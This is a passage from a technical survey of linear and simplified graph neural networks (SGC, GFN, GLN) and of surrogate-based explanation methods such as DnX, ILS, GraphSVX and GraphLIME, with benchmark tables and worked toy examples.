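Some of these scores come from models without readable weights. On CiteSeer and Amazon-Photo, the best version used a richer set of features, either several hops side by side or random nonlinear functions of the features. Gaur and Sharma also allowed an optional final step, Correct-and-Smooth, which adjusts predictions by spreading the errors on labelled nodes to their neighbours. With this step, a node's prediction depends partly on its neighbours' labels, and Θ does not capture that dependence. Someone who wants to read Θ would need to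 measure the gap again without these additions, and would probably find it slightly larger.

### Few labels and many features

These benchmarks favour linear models because labels are scarce relative to features, which has little to do with graphs. The standard Cora task has ten times as many features as labelled papers. A linear classifier can therefore almost always fit the training labels perfectly, so activations can't improve the fit and may only make overfitting easier.

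Vignac, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2019), in *On the Choice of Graph Neural Network Architectures*, tested this explanation by changing the proportions. They replaced the features with 300 random mixtures of them and used half the nodes for training. On Cora, SGC then scored 70.0%, an MLP on the averaged features 79.3% and a GCN 80.9%. The GCN beat SGC by less on the other two networks, 2.9 points on CiteSeer and 1.9 on PubMed.

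The middle model, which replaces SGC's linear classifier with an MLP, recovers 9.3 points of the 10.9-point gap on Cora. The remaining 1.6 points are within the margin of error. Most of the gap therefore comes from SGC's lack of a nonlinear function of the averaged features, and there is no clear sign that activations between the rounds of averaging helped.

However, the random mixtures especially handicap a linear model. SGC can learn only 300 weights per class instead of 1,433, so it can no longer weight each word independently. Vignac and colleagues quote an accuracy of 80.2% for SGC with the original words and only 20 labels per class, so the mixing lowered its accuracy by more than the extra labels raised it. The GCN's accuracy rose slightly, from 79.4% to 80.9%. The experiment shows that equal scores on the standard task don't carry over to data with few features, but it doesn't show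 how large the gap would be with thousands of labels and the original words.

### Graph classification and the readout

SGC did much worse at labelling whole graphs. Wu and colleagues replaced the GCN in an existing graph classifier with SGC and obtained 71.0% on NCI1, a set of chemical compounds, and 76.2% on COLLAB, a set of collaboration networks. These scores were about as good as the GCN version's but far below those of GIN, a network that sums over neighbours and passes each sum through an MLP. On QM8, which tests predictions of quantum-chemical properties of small molecules, SGC's average error was 0.03, compared with 0.01 for two more elaborate networks.

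A graph classifier can be nonlinear in two places: the aggregation, which mixes neighbours' features, and the readout, which combines all the nodes into one prediction. In *Are Powerful Graph Neural Nets Necessary*, Chen, Bian and Sun (2019) linearised them one at a time. Their Graph Feature Network (GFN) has a linear aggregation and a nonlinear readout. It gives each node its degree and the blocks X, SX, S²X and S³X, passes each node's features through an MLP, sums the results and passes the total through another MLP. Their Graph Linear Network (GLN) starts from the same features but sums them directly over the nodes and applies a linear classifier. The table gives test accuracies in per cent on five biological datasets.

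| Dataset | GCN | GFN (linear aggregation) | GLN (fully linear) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 87.20 | 90.84 | 82.85 |
| NCI1 | 83.65 | 82.77 | 68.61 |
| PROTEINS | 75.65 | 76.46 | 75.65 |
| D&D | 79.12 | 78.78 | 76.75 |
| ENZYMES | 66.50 | 70.17 | 43.83 |
| Average | 78.42 | 79.80 | 69.54 |

Linearising the aggregation did not reduce accuracy on average, but linearising the readout as well reduced it by about ten points. Results were similar on five social network datasets, where average accuracy was 62.47 for the GCN, 62.66 for GFN and 58.41 for GLN.

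Because its readout is linear, GLN can count how often two properties occur in a molecule, but not how often they occur at the same atom. Suppose one graph has two nodes with averaged features (1, 1) and (0, 0), and another has two nodes with (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both graphs have the total (1, 1), so GLN must give them the same logits. An MLP that computes ReLU(f1 + f2 − 1) at each node before adding gives 1 for the first graph and 0 for the second.

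The averages hide large differences between datasets. GLN ties with the GCN on PROTEINS and comes within 0.2 points of it on IMDB-B, one of the social datasets, but trails by 15 points on NCI1 and by 23 on ENZYMES. A practitioner with data like PROTEINS could use the fully linear model and read its weights. GFN, by contrast, trains faster than a GCN but is hardly easier to interpret, because it has one MLP at each node and another after the sum.

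The GCN usually fitted the training graphs better than GFN but did no better on the test graphs. Chen and colleagues checked whether more data would favour the GCN by training both on samples of between 10% and 100% of their largest dataset, which has 11,929 graphs, and found no such trend. They suggest that linear aggregation may suit these datasets, or that the datasets may be too simple for a more powerful model to do better.

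### An exact formula for the error

These results don't explain why linear averaging suits one dataset and not another. Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Why Does Your Graph Neural Network Fail on Some Graphs*, derive the exact error of a linear GNN, whereas earlier theory mostly gave loose upper bounds. They derive it for ridge regression on averaged features, with numerical targets rather than classes. They assume that the features and targets are both built from the patterns that S shrinks or preserves, and that the training nodes are representative of the whole graph.

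Let aᵢ be the strength of pattern i in the averaged features and tᵢ its strength in the true targets, where strength means squared size. Let c be the noise variance multiplied by the ratio of all nodes to labelled nodes, so that c falls as the number of labels grows. In the simplest case of the theorem, where the true weights favour no direction, the terms combine into

error = Σᵢ c(aᵢ² + c tᵢ)/(aᵢ + c)².

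The part with aᵢ² comes from fitting noise, and the part with tᵢ comes from missing the signal. Each term is smallest when aᵢ = tᵢ, so the best filter gives every pattern the same strength in the features as in the targets.

On the ring, two rounds of averaging shrink every deviation from the mean to 1/9 of its size, and so to 1/81 of its strength. With c = 0.1, if a pattern that starts with strength 1 is pure noise (tᵢ = 0), averaging reduces its contribution to the error from 0.083 to 0.001. If the pattern carries signal of strength 1, averaging raises that contribution from 0.09 to 0.79. Averaging can therefore help or harm accuracy a lot, depending on which patterns distinguish the targets.

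When a pattern is missing from the averaged features, aᵢ is zero and all of tᵢ becomes error. Ayday and colleagues call the total of these losses the misalignment. On real data, they estimate it as the share of the variation in labels that no linear combination of the columns of SX can reproduce. Cora and CiteSeer have low misalignment, and a GCN does well on them. Wikipedia, a graph whose node features carry most of the signal, has high misalignment, and concatenating the links and features works better there than averaging the features over the links. Ayday and colleagues conclude that most common benchmarks favour graph convolution and so can't reveal its weaknesses.

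The score needs correcting before it can serve as a diagnostic. CiteSeer has 3,703 features and only 3,327 nodes, so linear combinations of its columns could reproduce almost any labels, including random ones. On Cora, random labels would score about 0.47 if all 1,433 columns were independent, because the columns would span 53% of the available dimensions. Comparing the scores for real and shuffled labels would show how much of the alignment is genuine.

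The theorem gives the error only for linear models, so it can't show how much accuracy activations would add. However, Ayday and colleagues found in experiments that nonlinear GNNs follow the same trends.

### Heterophilic graphs

A low misalignment score doesn't guarantee that a GCN will be accurate. GCNs do badly on Squirrel and Chameleon, two heterophilic datasets, even though neither dataset has an especially high score. The averaged features still contain the patterns that distinguish the classes, but averaging has weakened those patterns relative to the noise.

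More heterophily doesn't always mean lower accuracy, though. When Ayday and colleagues added more and more links between papers of different classes to Cora, the accuracy of a GCN first fell and then began to recover. A toy case suggests why. Suppose a feature is 1 in one class and −1 in the other. If a node of the first class has one neighbour of its own class and two of the other, the average over the node and its neighbours is (1+1−1−1)/4 = 0, which doesn't distinguish the classes. If all three neighbours belong to the other class, the average is −1/2, and a linear classifier can recover the class by giving the feature a negative weight.

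Arnaiz-Rodríguez and Errica (2025) give a more extreme example in *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*. In their graph, every link joins nodes of different classes and all nodes have identical features, but nodes in different classes have different numbers of neighbours. Summing the features over neighbours counts the neighbours, so one linear step separates the classes perfectly. Averaging would give every node the same value, so it could not separate them. In their opposite example, nearly all links join nodes of the same class, but the class depends on whether a node is more than five links from a particular node, which no model with a few rounds of averaging can determine.

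SGC has generally done poorly on recent heterophilic benchmarks. *S³GNN* (2026), a paper on long-range graph learning, reports scores for SGC with one round of averaging, and *Beyond Oversquashing* (2026) reports scores for a GCN on the same four datasets. Gaur and Sharma report scores for three more networks. In Roman-empire the nodes are words from an encyclopedia article, and in Minesweeper they are the cells of a game board. The first two rows give accuracy in per cent. The last two give ROC-AUC, the percentage of pairs with one node from each class that the model ranks in the right order. Chance is 50.

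| Dataset | SGC, one round (*S³GNN*) | GCN (*Beyond Oversquashing*) | Plain two-layer GCN (Gaur and Sharma) | Plain two-layer GraphSAGE (Gaur and Sharma) | Tuned GCN (Gaur and Sharma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-empire | 44.6 | 73.7 | 59.3 | 83.7 | 91.5 |
| Amazon-ratings | 40.7 | 48.7 | 51.7 | 54.5 | 54.2 |
| Minesweeper | 82.0 | 89.8 | 74.1 | 90.7 | 97.9 |
| Tolokers | 73.8 | 83.6 | – | – | 86.2 |

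The scores come from different experiments, so small differences mean little, but some differences are very large. On Roman-empire, the gap between SGC and a GCN ranges from 15 to 47 points, depending on which GCN is used. The tuned version has nine layers, normalisation and skip connections. On Minesweeper, SGC beats the plain GCN by eight points.

Activations can't explain the whole gap, because the plain GCN and GraphSAGE both have them, and GraphSAGE scores 24 points higher on Roman-empire at the same depth. The main difference between the two is that GraphSAGE learns separate weights for a node's own features and its neighbours' features. SGC doesn't, but a linear model can, for example by learning separate weights for X, SX and S²X. That model is a fairer baseline than SGC on a heterophilic graph. It may not close the gap, since Gaur and Sharma describe linear models as reaching a ceiling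 on such graphs. They switched to a nonlinear kernel method for these graphs, and it scored 83.0% on Roman-empire, about the same as the plain GraphSAGE.

These datasets differ from Cora in more than heterophily. Minesweeper has seven features for 10,000 nodes and Tolokers has ten for 11,758, and Vignac and colleagues' results suggest that a linear classifier would struggle with so few features and so many examples.

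Banihashem, JafariRaviz and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation*, isolate the effect of activations applied while averaging features across the graph. In their model, each node repeatedly takes a weighted average of its original features and its neighbours' current values, then applies a fixed function to the result, until the values settle. This stage has no learned weights, and an MLP then classifies the nodes. The linear version omits the function, while the nonlinear versions use a form of tanh, which limits large values. They chose the settings for every version from the same range.

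On Wisconsin, the linear version scored 70.8% and the best nonlinear version 81.8%. On Squirrel they almost tied, at 41.7% and 41.8%. Picking the best of four activation functions after seeing the test scores favours the nonlinear versions. However, one of the four, a mildly scaled tanh, beat the linear version on all nine datasets, by margins ranging from 0.1 points on Squirrel to 9.0 on Wisconsin. On three much larger graphs, the linear version and the one nonlinear version that Banihashem and colleagues tried had similar accuracy.

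These results qualify Chen and colleagues' finding that nonlinear aggregation adds nothing, since here it helps even when an MLP follows. But the choice of filter made a larger difference than the nonlinearity. The linear version beat a standard GCN on all six heterophilic graphs in the comparison, by 16 points on Wisconsin and 12 on Squirrel. Its averaging always keeps a share of each node's original features, which the GCN's averaging gradually dilutes.

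### What a linear model can express and what training finds

A linear model may score badly because it can't represent a good classifier or because training didn't find one that it can represent, and these two problems call for different remedies.

*How Powerful are Spectral Graph Neural Networks* (2022) proves that a linear model with an adjustable filter can assign any values to the nodes if no two patterns have the same frequency and the features contain every pattern. The ring fails both conditions. The patterns (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) have the same frequency, and the first feature, (6, 0, 0, 0), contains none of the second pattern, so every filter applied to the first feature alone gives nodes 2 and 4 the same value. The second feature distinguishes them because it is 3 at node 2 and 0 at node 4. Adding a constant to the model doesn't always supply the missing patterns.

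This result doesn't apply to SGC, whose filter is fixed. It also doesn't guarantee good predictions on new nodes, because a model that can assign any values to the nodes can also fit random labels.

*Linear GCNs Need Better Bias, Not More Expressive Power* (2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, shows how different the two questions can be. Its models transform the features linearly, sum them over neighbours and then apply an MLP. A sum can preserve which features the neighbours have and how many have each, whereas an average loses the counts. This gives the models the same power to tell graphs apart as the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, a standard procedure that also sets the limit for most GNNs.

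The models matched the strongest graph-learning methods only after distillation, in which they learned to reproduce the outputs of a more complex GNN. When they learned directly from the labels, they often failed to generalise, even though weights that gave good predictions existed. A low score for a linear aggregation trained from scratch is therefore poor evidence that the task needs a nonlinear one. However, the classifier in these models is still an MLP, so the result doesn't show that a fully linear model with readable weights could do as well.

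Ness and colleagues found a related problem in trained GNNs. For many heterophilic nodes that a network misclassified, retraining only its last linear layer often corrected the prediction. The information needed to classify these nodes was still present after aggregation, but the original classifier did not use it.

A low score for SGC has fewer possible causes. Training always finds the best fit to the labels, so either no Θ works well or there were too few labels to identify a good one. Distillation can help separate these cases, because a trained GNN provides outputs for every node, not just the labelled ones. SGC can be fitted to the GNN's outputs on most of the nodes and its accuracy measured on the rest. If its accuracy there is close to the GNN's, a good Θ exists and the shortage of labels caused the low score. If it stays well below the GNN's even with many nodes to fit, the linear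 form is probably too restrictive, and replacing the network with SGC would noticeably reduce accuracy.

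## Fitting a linear surrogate to a trained network

To explain a network that is already in use, an SGC must be trained on the network's outputs rather than the true labels. Its weights then describe the network, at least approximately. Distill n' Explain (DnX), the method of Pereira and colleagues, queries the network, fits an SGC to its outputs, and then explains the SGC.

### Distilling the network into an SGC

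The first step is to run the trained network once on the whole graph and record its class probabilities at every node.

Let pᵢc be the network's probability for class c at node i, and qᵢc the SGC's. DnX chooses the weights Θ that minimise

Σᵢ Σc pᵢc log(pᵢc / qᵢc).

The surrogate is fitted by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's class probabilities and its own, summed over nodes. The divergence is zero when the probabilities match, and it can distinguish surrogates that predict the same class with different probabilities. If the network gives a node the probabilities (0.9, 0.1), a surrogate that gives (0.8, 0.2) adds 0.04 to the sum, and one that gives (0.6, 0.4) adds 0.23. This is logistic regression with the network's probabilities in place of labels, so the optimisation problem is convex. Pereira and colleagues used three rounds of averaging to match their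 three-layer networks. Distilling a GCN took between 3 and 32 seconds per graph.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between a node's logits. Adding the same number to a word's weight for every class therefore changes the word's contribution to each logit but not the probabilities. A penalty on large weights makes each word's weights sum to zero over the classes, but this is a convention, so it isn't evidence about the network. Explaining the difference between two logits, such as those of the predicted class and the runner-up, is safer because the added number cancels.

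A surrogate can also fit well without capturing anything about the network, especially on a graph like CiteSeer, which has more features than nodes. Testing the surrogate on nodes left out of the fit would reveal this, but Pereira and colleagues fitted their surrogates on every node, so their agreement rates measure only how well the surrogates fit those nodes.

### Explaining the surrogate by node or by feature

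In an SGC, the logits of node i are a sum with one term per node. Node j's term is

cⱼ = (S^K)ᵢⱼ xⱼ Θ,

which has one entry per class, and the terms and any bias add up to the logits exactly. DnX and its faster variant, FastDnX, both start from these terms.

FastDnX scores node j by the dot product of its term, cⱼ, with the sum of all the terms. A node scores highly if its term is large and points in the same direction as the total. Computing the score takes no optimisation and gives the same answer every time. The score combines all the classes, so it differs from the node's contribution to the predicted class, which is the entry of cⱼ for that class.

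DnX instead looks for a mask, a weight eⱼ for each node, that minimises

‖Σⱼ eⱼcⱼ − Σⱼ cⱼ‖².

Setting every weight to one would be a perfect solution, but it would keep all the nodes and so be useless as an explanation. DnX therefore requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, which gives a convex program.

The constraint turns the masked sum into a weighted average of the nodes' terms, which favours a few nodes with large terms. With C classes, at least one best mask has at most C + 1 nonzero weights. That means at most three nodes in a two-class task, although some of the structures DnX must find in its tests contain nine. Pereira and colleagues compute the mask with a softmax, which never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the order of the remaining nodes may depend partly on when the optimisation stops.

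To see which features matter, one can split each term further. Feature k at node j contributes

(S^K)ᵢⱼ Xⱼₖ Θₖc

to node i's logit for class c. These numbers form a table with a row for each node and a column for each feature. Each row adds up to a node's contribution, which is what FastDnX uses. Each column adds up to a feature's contribution, (S^K X)ᵢₖ Θₖc. Pereira and colleagues score only nodes and links, but the column totals come from the same surrogate at no extra cost.

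### A surrogate for the four-node network

The four-node network has only one logit of interest, so ordinary least squares on the logits can replace the KL fit. The regression's inputs are the features after two rounds of averaging, S²X. The network has no biases and outputs zero when every feature is zero, so the surrogate has no intercept.

| Node | Feature 1 in S²X | Feature 2 in S²X | Network's logit | Surrogate's logit |
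|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | 3.08 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 3.00 | 3.33 | 3.19 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.81 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 3.00 | 2.88 |

The fitted weights are about (0.29, 0.93). The surrogate reproduces about 80% of the variation in the network's logits (R² ≈ 0.80). At node 1 the surrogate's logit is 3.08, with 0.58 from feature 1 and 2.49 from feature 2 (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding).

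Removing the activations gave the weights (1, 0), so the second feature had no effect. The surrogate, however, attributes the predictions mostly to the second feature, because that feature's averaged values follow the network's logits across nodes. Both are highest at node 3 and lowest at nodes 1 and 4. The first feature's average is highest at node 1, where the logit is tied for lowest.

Node 1's logit is the sum of 0.58 from node 1 itself, 0.62 from node 2, 1.87 from node 3 and nothing from node 4. FastDnX would rank the nodes in the order 3, 2, 1, 4. DnX would put all its weight on node 3, because a weighted average of these four numbers is closest to their total when it equals the largest of them.

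The weights also depend on whether the fit includes an intercept. With one, the weights become (−0.07, 0.64), the intercept is 1.43 and R² rises to 0.97. The second feature still matters most, but the first feature's weight changes sign and the intercept accounts for almost half of node 1's logit. Four nodes are very few for fitting three numbers, and a real graph would usually give more stable weights.

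A linear surrogate can have a high R² against a network's predictions and still fit the actual data poorly. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) uses this R² to score how nearly linear a trained network is. For a network that predicted medical insurance costs, the surrogate reached an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the actual costs, while a linear model trained directly on the costs reached 0.78.

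The fit can also vary a lot across inputs. Eshbaugh trained another network on California house prices, leaving out the areas with the lowest and highest incomes. The surrogate's R² was about 0.65 on the middle incomes but 0.29 on the lowest tenth. These were ordinary networks without a graph, but a surrogate for a GNN could also fit some kinds of node much worse than others, so it helps to compare the surrogate with the network at the node being explained as well as on average.

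### How DnX performed on eight benchmarks

Pereira and colleagues tested DnX on six artificial graphs and two real ones. Each artificial graph consists of a random graph or a tree with many copies of a small motif attached, such as a house or a grid. The network classifies nodes by their place in this structure. When it classifies a node in a motif, the nodes of that motif count as the correct explanation. An explainer's score is the percentage of these nodes that it finds.

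The DnX paper compares DnX with three other explainers. GNNExplainer learns a mask over the links that preserves as much information about the prediction as possible. PGExplainer trains a neural network to produce such masks, and PGMExplainer fits a probabilistic model to the network's outputs on altered inputs. The table gives the scores for explanations of a three-layer GCN. The last row gives the scores for ranking the nodes by their entries in S³, a simple rule that the paper proposes as a check on the benchmarks.

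| Explainer | BA-House | BA-Community | BA-Grids | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grids | BA-Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 77.5 | 64.7 | 89.2 | 77.2 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| PGExplainer | 95.0 | 70.6 | 86.2 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 98.2 |
| PGMExplainer | 97.9 | 92.2 | 88.6 | 94.1 | 86.8 | 97.5 |
| DnX | 97.7 | 94.6 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 80.2 | 99.6 |
| FastDnX | 99.6 | 95.4 | 93.9 | 87.3 | 85.0 | 99.8 |
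| Entries of S³ | 99.9 | 98.1 | 99.9 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 99.9 |

FastDnX beat the three rival explainers on four of the six graphs, and PGMExplainer did best on the two built from trees. Results were broadly similar for three other GNN architectures. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer score links, so Pereira and colleagues had to convert those scores to node scores, which may have put these two explainers at a disadvantage. When they compared link scores instead, PGExplainer came first on five of the six graphs for the GCN.

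The two real graphs record how much Bitcoin traders trust one another, and experts supplied the correct explanations. DnX did better than FastDnX on these graphs. Of the top three nodes in each DnX explanation, 95.8% were correct on one graph and 94.8% on the other, compared with 81.5% and 82.4% for the best competing method.

FastDnX was also up to 65,000 times faster than GNNExplainer. On the Bitcoin graphs, it was about 100 times faster than GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, and more than 40,000 times faster than PGMExplainer. These timings divide the distillation time among all the nodes to be explained. Explaining a single prediction still requires the full distillation, which removes much of the speed advantage.

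The S³ rule, in the last row of the table, ranks first for accuracy on all six graphs, yet it uses neither the network nor the features. It works because most nodes in the motifs have a different number of neighbours from nodes elsewhere in the graph, so an explainer can find the motifs from the links alone. Pereira and colleagues conclude that simple inductive biases can do very well on these benchmarks. A high accuracy score therefore doesn't show that an explainer has found what the network uses.

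BA-Community gives another reason for doubt. The surrogate agreed with the GCN on only 86.6% of that graph's nodes, the lowest rate of all eight graphs, but its explanations still scored about 95%. The surrogate often confused positions within a motif, but the benchmark only requires it to distinguish motifs from the rest of the graph, which it could do.

None of these scores measures how well features are ranked, because in the main experiments each node's features encoded only its number of neighbours and the correct explanations were sets of nodes. The scores therefore do not show whether the weights in Θ identify the words a text classifier relies on.

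### What the faithfulness bound assumes

Pereira and colleagues prove that a good surrogate leads to faithful explanations. They call an explanation of a node's prediction faithful if applying its mask hardly changes the network's probabilities, both on the original features and on slightly noisy copies of them.

Let Φ be the network and Ψ the surrogate. Let G′ stand for the node's neighbourhood, with or without noise, and t(G′) for the same neighbourhood after masking. The theorem is

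average of ‖Φ(G′) − Φ(t(G′))‖ ≤ γ‖Δ‖ + 2α,

where the average runs over the original and the noisy copies. The term γ‖Δ‖ limits how unfaithful the explanation can be to the surrogate. Δ is the change that the mask makes to the node's row of S^K, and γ depends on the sizes of the weights, features and noise. The distillation error, α, is the largest distance allowed between the network's probabilities and the surrogate's.

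The proof uses the surrogate Ψ to bound the distance from Φ(G′) to Φ(t(G′)) by the sum of three distances: from Φ(G′) to Ψ(G′), from Ψ(G′) to Ψ(t(G′)), and from Ψ(t(G′)) to Φ(t(G′)). The middle distance is at most γ‖Δ‖, and the other two are each at most α. The bound α therefore has to hold on the noisy and masked graphs as well as on the original. With ten noisy copies, the proof uses 22 distances between the network and the surrogate, but the KL loss used in distillation measures only the one on the original graph.

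The difference matters even in the four-node network. If the competing class has a logit of zero, the distance between the two models' probabilities on the original graph is at most 0.008 at any node. Masking node 3 by setting its features to zero lowers node 1's logit to 2 in the network but to 1.21 in the surrogate. The distance between their probabilities at node 1 is then 0.16, about 20 times the maximum on the original graph.

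The other term, γ‖Δ‖, can be too large to be useful. For the same mask, the formula in the proof gives a value of about 2.1, but two sets of probabilities can never be more than √2 (about 1.41) apart, so the bound would hold here for any explanation.

A close fit on the original graph does not guarantee a faithful explanation. One can measure α properly by running the network and its linear surrogate on masked and noisy copies of the graph. If their outputs differ widely, adding the network's outputs on those copies to the distillation loss should reduce the gap, provided a linear model can fit them.

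Networks can behave erratically on altered graphs. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, trained a GCN on graphs whose links all had a weight of one. When they lowered the weights to 0.9 inside the motif and 0.3 elsewhere, much as an explainer's mask might, the GCN misclassified a graph it had got right before. Their remedy, STORE, trains a second GNN on both the original and reweighted graphs, then explains the second GNN instead of the first. On MUTAG, a set of molecules, this raised PGExplainer's score for finding the known explanation from 0.53 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance.

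STORE, however, trains its surrogate on the true labels rather than the original network's outputs. If the surrogate stays accurate on masked graphs where the original fails, the two models disagree more there, which is the opposite of what the bound requires. The argument that they share an explanation depends on both models being close to the best possible accuracy and on there being only one correct explanation. Someone auditing a particular network would do better to fit the surrogate to that network's outputs on the masked graphs, including its mistakes.

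An SGC is also a poor match for networks that classify whole graphs, and Pereira and colleagues don't expect DnX to work on them without changes. In *B-XAIC Dataset*, a benchmark of 50,000 molecules, Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) note more generally that DnX's explanations are faithful to the surrogate and may get worse where the surrogate can't imitate the GNN.

### Surrogates fitted around one prediction

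A linear model may describe a network well near one input even if it can't do so across the whole graph. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason for fitting surrogates locally. Local methods run the network on inputs close to the one of interest, or on nearby nodes, and fit a simple model to the outputs.

*Explaining Graph Neural Networks Using Interpretable Local Surrogates* (Heidari, Taslakian and Rabusseau, 2023) presents the most direct version of this approach, called Interpretable Local Surrogates (ILS). ILS keeps the graph's links fixed, adds normally distributed noise to every feature of every node, and records the network's output for one class. After many repetitions, it fits a linear model with a separate weight for each feature at each node. Only a chosen number of nodes may have nonzero weights. To select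 them, a greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the node whose features best account for the remaining error, then refits the weights for all the nodes picked so far.

The amount of noise determines what the weights mean. With normally distributed noise, an intercept and no limit on the number of nodes, the best weight for a feature is the network's slope in that feature, averaged over the noise. For a ReLU, this average slope is the fraction of noisy inputs for which the unit is on. In the four-node network, ReLU(f1−f2) receives 1 at node 1 and −2 at node 2. If the noise in its input has a standard deviation of 1, its average slope is 0.84 at node 1 and 0.02 at node 2. If the standard deviation is 3, the slopes are 0.63 and 0.25. The weights therefore describe the network at the input itself when the noise is small, but larger noise reduces the difference between units that are on and units that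 are off.

Heidari and colleagues' formula has no intercept. If the network has biases, fitting the formula distorts the feature weights to compensate for the missing constant. Adding an intercept easily fixes this.

On the six artificial graphs, ILS scored between 90.0 and 99.7. It beat FastDnX on four of them but scored below the S³ rule on all six. A more informative test used graphs whose label was the sum of the node features in a five-node motif. ILS found 96.6% of the motif's nodes, and PGExplainer found 85.7%. When the label instead depended on the motif's shape and the features were random, ILS found only 44.3%, because a surrogate that is linear in the features captures little of a prediction that depends on the links.

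*GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) creates each sample by switching off some features of the node being explained and some of the other nodes, instead of adding noise. A feature that is switched off takes its average value in the data, and a node that is switched off loses its links. GraphSVX then fits a linear regression that predicts the network's output from which features and nodes were on. The regression gives the most weight to samples in which nearly everything or almost nothing is on.

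If the regression uses these weights and the samples cover every combination, the coefficients are Shapley values. The Shapley value of a feature or node is the change in the output when it is switched on, averaged over every order in which they could all be switched on. In the four-node network, node 1 has a hidden sum of 2. Deleting each feature in turn gave f1 a credit of 1 and f2 a credit of 0, while keeping each alone gave them 2 and 1. With zero as the value for "off", the Shapley values are the averages of these credits, 1.5 for f1 and 0.5 for f2, which add up to the hidden sum.

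Duval and Malliaros want a switched-off feature to represent an average over the data. They replace the feature with its mean, which achieves this only if the features are independent and the model is linear, and they assume both. A GNN with ReLUs is not linear, so the coefficients describe how the network responds when switched-off features take their mean values, but not its average response over the data.

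GraphSVX's feature scores also cover only the explained node's features. In the four-node network, the second feature is zero at node 1 and reaches that node's logit through nodes 2 and 3, so its influence would appear in the node scores for 2 and 3. Scoring a feature across the neighbourhood requires a variant that changes the feature at every node together and leaves out the node scores.

Sampling takes a lot of compute because the number of combinations doubles with every feature or node. GraphSVX therefore ignores features close to their average and samples features and nodes separately. Even so, Akkas (2025) found in *Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference* that GraphSVX couldn't explain all the nodes of PubMed within ten hours. *GNNShap* (2024), a faster method that scores links, used GraphSVX as a baseline with its feature explanations turned off, so that comparison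 doesn't test GraphSVX's feature scores.

*GraphLIME* (Huang, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) produces a list of features by fitting similarities between nodes rather than the feature values themselves. Its samples are the real, unaltered nodes within a few links of the explained node. For each feature, the method computes how similar every pair of these nodes is. It does the same for the network's outputs, then fits a weighted sum of the feature similarities to the output similarities. This procedure, HSIC Lasso, requires non-negative weights and pushes most of them to zero.

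A word gets a large weight if nodes that are alike in that word also tend to get similar predictions. The weights can pick out relevant words, but they can't serve as contributions to a logit, because they don't add up to it and have no sign to show whether a word makes a class more or less likely.

Huang and colleagues argue that a linear surrogate may be unfaithful where the network is highly nonlinear. They compared GraphLIME, which fits a nonlinear surrogate, with LIME, a general method that perturbs the input and fits a sparse linear model. After they added ten meaningless features to Cora and PubMed, GraphLIME rarely selected any of them, while LIME typically selected one to four. They also marked 30% of the features as untrustworthy and tested whether the explanations could identify the predictions that depended on them. On Cora, with ten features per explanation and a GraphSAGE network,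 GraphLIME scored 95.3 out of 100 and LIME 89.3. But LIME, unlike GraphLIME, ignores the graph when it samples, so its lower scores may not be due to linearity.

| Method | Samples | Model fitted | What its weights describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnX, FastDnX | All nodes, unaltered | SGC | Effect of averaged features across the graph |
| ILS | One neighbourhood with noisy features | Sparse linear model | Average slope near one input |
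| GraphSVX | One neighbourhood with parts switched off | Weighted linear regression | Shapley values for one prediction |
| GraphLIME | Nearby nodes, unaltered | HSIC Lasso | Association between a feature and the outputs nearby |

### Choosing the neighbourhood, the perturbations and the sparsity

A K-layer GNN's prediction for a node depends only on nodes within K links, so a local surrogate needs only those nodes. ILS applies this limit to save time. The computation needed for a local explanation then depends on the size of the neighbourhood rather than the whole graph, so local surrogates are well suited to explaining a few predictions in a very large graph. For thousands of predictions, a single distilled SGC needs far less computation.

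For GraphLIME, the neighbourhood also determines the number of samples. Papers in Cora have four links on average, so a paper may have only a few dozen others within two links. GraphLIME has to select from 1,433 words using only those samples. A wider neighbourhood gives more samples but makes the explanation less local.

Perturbations should make sense for the data. Normally distributed noise suits measurements such as temperature, but not a feature that records whether a paper contains a word. That feature can only be 0 or 1, and the noise would give it values such as 0.3 or a negative number. Switching values between 0 and 1 is more realistic, though a random selection of words may still look nothing like a real paper.

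Samples of real nodes are realistic, but they can't separate the effects of features that always occur together. If "neural" and "network" always appear in the same papers, a surrogate fitted to those papers can't show which word the GNN uses. Independent perturbations can reveal this because they sometimes change one word and not the other. They are better for studying the GNN, as long as it doesn't behave strangely on the altered inputs.

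A full set of local weights is usually too large to read or to fit. In Cora, a neighbourhood of 30 papers has 30 × 1,433 = 42,990 weights. ILS reduces the number by allowing only a few nodes, which identifies the nodes that matter. To identify the words that matter, one would instead group each word's weights across all the nodes and limit the number of words. Heidari and colleagues suggest this as a future direction but haven't tested it.

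A strict limit on how many words the surrogate uses shortens the explanation but leaves out real effects, and the remaining weights may change to make up for them. To choose the limit, one can fit the surrogate on some perturbed inputs, measure its error on others, and add words until the error stops falling noticeably. If the error is still large with every word included, the network isn't close to linear over that range of perturbations, and the noise needs to be smaller.

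## Extracting the exact linear map at one input

A local surrogate estimates a network's slopes near one input by sampling. If the network uses ReLUs and a fixed S, sampling is unnecessary because the slopes follow exactly from the weights and a record of which hidden units are on.

### Replacing each ReLU with a gate

To find the local linear map, one runs the network on the input of interest and records a gate for each hidden unit at each node, 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The gates form a matrix G with one row per node and one column per hidden unit. The logits of the two-layer GCN are then

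S (G ⊙ (S X W₀)) W₁,

where ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. As long as G keeps its recorded values, this expression is linear in X.

Expanding it gives the weight of every input. In node i's logit for class c, feature k at node j has the weight

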